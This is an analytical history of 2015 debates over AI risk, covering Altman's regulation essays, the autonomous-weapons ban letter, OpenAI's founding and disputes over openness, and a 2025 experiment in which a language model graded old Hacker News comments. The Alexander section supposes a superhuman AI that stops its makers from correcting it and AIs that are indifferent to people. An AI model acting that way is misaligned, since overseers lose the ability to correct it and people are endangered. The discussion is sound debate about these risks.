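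A sceptic could also question Altman's expertise, since he was an investor who had studied AI as an undergraduate but was not a researcher. He thanked Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs the AI company Anthropic, for reading drafts. They were more expert than he was, but Muehlhauser and Karnofsky already took the risk seriously, so their help is not independent support. A sceptic could question Altman's motives too, because in December he became co-chair of OpenAI, the kind of group that might have qualified for money under his fourth proposal. Nothing in the essay suggests that he had this in mind in March, and it would be odd for an investor seeking profit to propose making companies open their systems to inspectors.

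Altman's next post, *Technology predictions*, mocked the sceptics with a list of famous mistakes about the limits of technology, some of which he thought were probably apocryphal. In one, the physicist Ernest Rutherford calls the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran. The last entry is "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which Altman attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

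The list is funny, but it proves only that experts are sometimes wrong to call something impossible. Nobody keeps a list of the things they correctly called impossible. One entry even undercuts the rest, because it makes fun of people who were sure that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014, and they were too optimistic about a technology rather than too sceptical. The joke was also no answer to someone who accepted that SMI was coming but thought Altman's rules would not work.

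European lawmakers later set a checkpoint of their own in the AI Act, passed in 2024. Under the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. This threshold is far more exact than anything in Altman's essay, and a company can work out before training whether it will cross it. But it measures only the computation used in training, and better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

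### The weapons letter

At the end of July 2015 Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced a second open letter, which FLI had helped to organise, at a conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories had an easier job than Altman in one respect, because they wanted to restrict what a machine does, not how clever it is. They defined autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention", according to the text reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. They thought such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades.

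The signatories' main argument was that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would almost certainly follow. Slashdot's *Musk, Woz, Hawking, and Robotics/AI Experts Urge Ban On Autonomous Weapons* (2015) quotes their prediction that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or expensive materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The signatories expected that terrorists and dictators would then get them too. They granted that robots could spare the lives of the soldiers they replaced, but thought this would make it easier for governments to go to war.

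Altman made this point about the bomb in February, and it is more convincing here because a quadcopter needs no data centre. But this also makes a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors check nuclear treaties largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, and a cheap drone contains nothing similar to track.

The number of signatures grew quickly. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers on July 27, although it counted Musk and Hawking among them. Two days later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 researchers, including 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, and over 11,000 other people. By January 15, 2016, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 researchers had signed, about 15% of the total, along with more than 17,000 others. Tegmark told a reporter that the experts who build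 the technology were refusing to have anything to do with such weapons, which was true of the 3,037 researchers who signed.

### Would a ban work?

The signatories wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but an inspector would struggle to apply most of that phrase. A drone that needs its pilot's permission to fire may be the same aircraft as one that does not, with different software. An army could pass an inspection in peacetime and change the software when a war began. "Offensive" is no easier to judge, since a robot that guards a border can usually cross it. *It has become death, destroyer of worlds* (2015), the MetaFilter post that shared the letter, rejected the idea that an "impotent registry" would stop people from using a technology to kill.

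Supporters replied that a ban could do some good even if people broke it. In The Conversation's *Open letter we must stop killer robots before they are built* (2015), one of the letter's backers argued that anyone who ignored the ban would have to develop the weapons alone, because there would be nowhere to buy them. The backer added that other armies could still use any defensive technology. Readers had a similar argument in the Boing Boing forum thread *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking call for ban on “autonomous weapons”*, partly about what a person could build in a garage. One reader answered that a company with Lockheed's research budget would make smaller and much more reliable weapons than any hobbyist could. The reader said a ban would reduce the supply, raise the price and cut research spending, or "at least flatten the curve". The same reader pointed out that old land mines still endanger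 the people who live near them, and asked others to imagine mines that hunt for people.

This is the best argument for the ban. It is strong when applied to terrorists and small states, but much weaker for the major military powers that most worried the signatories. Those powers do not need to buy their weapons, and the signatories themselves said that one of them pushing ahead would be enough to start the arms race.

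People also disagreed about whether the weapons would be worse than soldiers. The philosopher Peter Asaro thought they would be. In *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay that Scientific American published in August, he doubted that software could tell civilians from combatants in a complex conflict or judge whether an attack was proportionate, both of which international law requires of people who fire weapons today. He added that if nobody could predict what a weapon would target, nobody would be responsible for the people it killed. The MetaFilter poster had a more technical version of this worry. They had little fear of a Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and worried more about bugs and people who did not understand how badly statistical software can do on unusual cases, which are common in war.

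Some other researchers expected autonomous weapons to commit fewer abuses than human soldiers, according to *Debating a Ban On Autonomous Weapons*, Lasrick's February 2016 Slashdot summary of a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A robot does not panic or take revenge, and it can hold its fire even at the risk of being destroyed. Whether this would save civilians depends on how well the robot can recognise them, which tests could in principle settle. Even if the robot did well, Asaro's point about responsibility would remain. The signatories' worry about easier wars would also remain, because an army that kills fewer civilians in each battle may still kill more in total if it fights more battles.

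The organisers had hoped to advance the United Nations talks on these weapons, which diplomats had held in Geneva that April under the Convention on Conventional Weapons. Ten years later the talks had still not produced a treaty. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of experts to work out what an agreement might contain and report to a conference in 2026. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three against.

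## December: OpenAI's founding and the dispute over openness

On December 11, 2015, Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, a new AI laboratory that they would co-chair. Altman had spent part of the year asking governments to regulate superhuman AI, and Musk had funded FLI's research grants. They now planned to develop advanced AI themselves and share it with everyone. They thought it would be most dangerous if a single owner controlled it, while their critics thought sharing it would be more dangerous.

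### What the founders promised

The founders announced OpenAI on the second-to-last day of a major machine-learning conference in Montreal. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI turns 10 today. Where will it be in another decade?* (2025), they had been planning for months, and a meeting at a Silicon Valley hotel in July had brought in many of the early staff. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, called the announcement "absolutely wonderful news". OpenAI did not yet have a laboratory, and its *Ten years* (2025) dates the start of its work to early January 2016.

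*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founders' text on FLI's website the same day. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher from Google, had written it with the rest of the team. They described OpenAI as a non-profit research company that could concentrate on benefiting humanity because it did not have to earn a return. The donors included Musk, Altman, YC co-founder Jessica Livingston, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and YC Research, a non-profit laboratory that YC had recently set up. Together they committed $1 billion, a hundred times what Musk had pledged to FLI, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

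The founders' promise to publish was weaker than it sounded. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman for the technology site Backchannel. His *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015) described the promise as a vow to make OpenAI's results public. Altman went further in the interview: "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

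The founders' wording also let OpenAI keep back whatever it judged too dangerous. They wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", a phrase that appears both in Conn's copy and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day. OpenAI's own page now lacks the word "safely", so the sentence there reads as a promise to share everything. A December 17 quotation of the line also lacks the word, so either OpenAI edited the page within a week or the person quoting it shortened it.

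### Two threads and a complaint

The announcement was the biggest story on Hacker News that day. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025), an archive of the site's front pages from that December, lists "Introducing OpenAI" with 1,107 points and 376 comments. The Levy interview came second, with 344 points and 171 comments. The January thread on "soft" AI had drawn 56 comments. Users may have upvoted the announcement for reasons other than AI risk, such as the billion dollars and the celebrities involved. The site's chief moderator reported to Altman, but a score of 1,107 still required votes from many ordinary users.

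One user of LessWrong, a forum where people had been discussing superintelligence for years, thought the Hacker News comments showed that people were willing to hold strong opinions about AI safety without any expertise in it. The user feared that OpenAI would turn the subject into a political issue like global warming. The user believed that only experts' opinions should count, but admitted that a donor could fund the wrong safety researchers for years without finding out. Telling programmers to defer to experts is not much help if it is that hard to tell which experts are right.

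Some people who might have improved the discussion stayed out of it. In *Questions for old LW members*, one user recalls writing little about AI on Hacker News in 2015 because even explaining why it is dangerous tends to make people enthusiastic about it. Another LessWrong user asked on Hacker News that December whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing, then invited LessWrong to discuss the comment.

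### Many AIs against Dr. Evil

Levy asked whether OpenAI, by giving its work to everyone, would also be giving it to Dr. Evil, the villain of the *Austin Powers* films. Musk said the founders had debated this "quite a bit".

Altman answered that most people are good and that together they can contain the bad ones. If everybody has AI, he argued, most AIs will work for good people and can stop the few that don't. A single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would face no such opposition, which would be a disaster if Dr. Evil got hold of it or if its owner meant well but the AI went wrong. He concluded that having many AIs is safer than having one. Musk added that each AI should be an extension of an individual person's will.

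This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allowed. Google, Facebook and others were already hiring every researcher they could find, so the founders could not have prevented AI by staying out of the field. Altman told Levy that secrecy had not often kept a technology safe and that somebody would have to decide who kept the secret, though he also said he was not certain. Programmers had their own reason to sympathise, since open-source software lets strangers find mistakes that its developers missed.

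Good people can outnumber bad ones and still lose if attacking is easier than defending. A LessWrong user pointed out that a bomber can pick the building with the fewest guards, while the defenders have to protect all of them. Another joked that the way to avoid trouble with biological weapons was presumably to give everyone equal access to them. How much the attacker's advantage matters depends on the weapon. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

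Altman's argument also assumes that people who have the research can use it. In 2015 a student could try out many new methods on a good desktop computer, but training a leading model now takes a data centre and enormous amounts of data. There could still be many AIs, but not one for every good person, because a published method now helps a rival company or a government far more than the individuals Altman and Musk wanted to empower.

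Patrick Lin, a philosopher who studies the ethics of automation, was more interested in OpenAI's founders than in Dr. Evil. In remarks that appear in Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What Will It Take to Build a Virtuous AI?* (2015), he asked who would get to define the good outcome that OpenAI promised for all. He noted that some of the backers had libertarian views that the public might not share. He also said that things can still go wrong without a profit motive; pride and the wish to be first can also make a laboratory careless.

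### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander published a much longer attack, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex on December 17. It drew 798 responses, more than both Hacker News threads combined. FLI, which was still spending Musk's money, republished the essay on its site.

Alexander asks the reader to imagine people in 1920 who foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one country will monopolise it. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they send the instructions to every household. A small mistake in building the bomb will destroy the hemisphere, and within a week somebody in each hemisphere has made one.

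Alexander thought Musk and Altman were wrong to focus on who would control the first superintelligence, because he expected nobody to control it. He would "cry tears of joy" if anyone could, even Dr. Evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so he wins any fair race. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers join him and give him a head start. If he then publishes what they find, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the testing.

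The race is fatal only if two further things are true. One is that a powerful AI is hard to control. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally tells people to drive off a cliff despite years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix the map, but a machine smarter than its makers might stop them from fixing it.

The other is a hard takeoff, the sudden jump from weak to superhuman AI that Bostrom had warned about. Alexander argued that evolution took 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He guessed that, on a scale of how much evolutionary work each brain required, a cow might score 90, a chimpanzee 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and a modern human 100. Human brains also have limits unrelated to thinking, such as the width of the birth canal. Once programmers had an AI as clever as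 a cow, they might reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superintelligence by multiplying the number by ten. Tests of the cow-level AI would reveal little about how the superintelligence would behave.

The history supports his argument less than it seems to. People with spears had brains much like ours, and the main thing they lacked was the knowledge that later generations built up. Getting from the spear to the bomb took many people a long time, and a machine that needs time for experiments might also be slow. But he was right that adding zeros would do a lot, though each one has been very expensive.

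Alexander also gave an example of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the Sun. AI has since improved over years instead of weeks, and people have had plenty of warning from the systems along the way. This is evidence against a jump from cow to genius, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research, which is when Bostrom thought the danger would come.

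Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. LessWrong users divided along similar lines. One wrote that people who do not expect a hard takeoff should prefer many slightly superhuman AIs to one. Another, replying to a hopeful comment about AIs cooperating with each other, wrote that this would do people no good if none of the AIs cared about them. A slow takeoff would not by itself make Altman's plan safe, because the AIs could still be indifferent to people if the control problem went unsolved. It would give people more chances to notice the failure and fix it.

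Alexander was less convincing when he dismissed the danger the founders were trying to prevent. He wrote that Microsoft had once seemed sure to dominate computing before Apple and Google overtook it, and that the government would break up any company that became too powerful. But an AI that can do most people's jobs would give its owner far more power than an operating system gives Microsoft, and a government might prefer to use such a company instead of breaking it up. Alexander answered that even this would be much better than extinction. He was right, but the comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is, and he gave no probabilities.

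### What the founders said in private

On January 2, 2016, after someone had sent Musk a link to Alexander's post, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that the post was about a hard takeoff. He said that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He added that sharing was good for recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied, "Yup." The public did not see Sutskever's message until OpenAI published it in 2024, during a dispute with Musk.

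Sutskever was conceding much of Alexander's case three weeks after the launch. Alexander had ended by hoping that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly, and Sutskever at least intended to have one. His position was also quite different from what Altman had told Levy, and anyone who joined or supported OpenAI because of that interview had reason to feel misled. The founders could fairly reply that the announcement had included the word "safely".

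Other emails show that the founders did not settle OpenAI's legal form until late. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". On November 20, three weeks before the launch, Musk wrote that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company alongside a non-profit would probably be better. Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and OpenAI published this message to show that he had questioned the non-profit from the start. As his opponent in court, OpenAI had a strong motive to choose emails that embarrassed him, but the message is still awkward for him.

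The $1 billion figure was partly for show. Musk had told Brockman and Altman that they needed a figure much bigger than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared to Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever the others did not give. According to OpenAI, it eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

### How the promises fared

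Donations on that scale could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In 2025 it turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a public purpose. The original non-profit controls the company and owns about a quarter of it. The arrangement looks much like the one Musk suggested in November 2015.

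OpenAI became less open in stages. On an early version of its mission page, it said it expected to need formal processes one day for keeping technologies private for safety reasons, but promised not to keep information private "for private benefit". In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it that November. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or how much computing power it had used. It cited safety, a reason the founders had allowed for in 2015, and competition, which the mission page had ruled out.

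A later Hacker News commenter quoted the 2015 promise to publish and wrote that OpenAI had "completely betrayed this". That is a fair criticism given what Altman told Levy, but it is too strong for the wording of the promise, which encouraged researchers to publish without obliging OpenAI to do so. In December 2015, a LessWrong user had noted that nothing would force OpenAI to keep publishing if it decided in two decades that this was unwise, a decision it reached in a little over three years.

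Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning the mission he had helped fund. He lost in 2026 because he had filed too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations.

Altman and Musk got the world of many AIs they had wanted, though mostly because companies competed, not because OpenAI gave its work away. When OpenAI explained its new structure in 2025, it wrote that its old cap on profits had suited a time when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not a world of "many great AGI companies" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Critics had worried about this kind of competition. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later essay from the LessWrong community, argues that OpenAI's existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and that publishing results would help people who cared less about safety. Like Alexander, its author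 thought this would be most dangerous in a fast takeoff.

### A machine grades the comments

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, was reading ten-year-old Hacker News threads and judging how prescient the comments were when he thought a language model might do this better. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) describes how he got Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to write the software in about three hours. The program took the 30 front-page stories from each day of December 2015 and sent them, with their comments, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model had to look up what had happened since, choose the most prescient and the most wrong comments, and grade individual users. It also scored each thread from 0 to 10 for how interesting it was in retrospect. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

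GPT-5.1 gave "Introducing OpenAI" a 10 for interest, the only 10 that day. The Levy interview got a 9, as did stories about Volkswagen's engineers and Uber's drivers. Karpathy had told the model to give high marks to subjects that were prominent or notable in retrospect, so the scores don't measure whether the commenters were right. Few things on the front page that December became more prominent than OpenAI.

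The letter grades were meant to measure foresight, but the model also gave them for other things. In the project's *Hall of Fame*, which ranks users by their average grade, one comment has a B+ although the model described it as "not especially predictive". The user who wrote it also has a C for a thread in which the model found no prediction. The user in third place has only five grades, against 41 for the user in second, so the third-place ranking may be partly luck. In the Hacker News discussion of the project, a commenter pointed out that a user could earn good marks for accuracy by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow.

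The grading of the OpenAI threads also had a conflict of interest, because an OpenAI model rated comments about OpenAI in a project by Karpathy, one of the company's founding members. A user who predicted in 2015 that OpenAI would drop its promises would get credit only if the company's own model rated that prediction as correct. Karpathy published his code and intermediate results, so anyone can run the same threads through another company's model and compare the grades. He chose only threads from December, so the comparison would still leave out the January letter, Altman's essays on regulation and the call to ban autonomous weapons.
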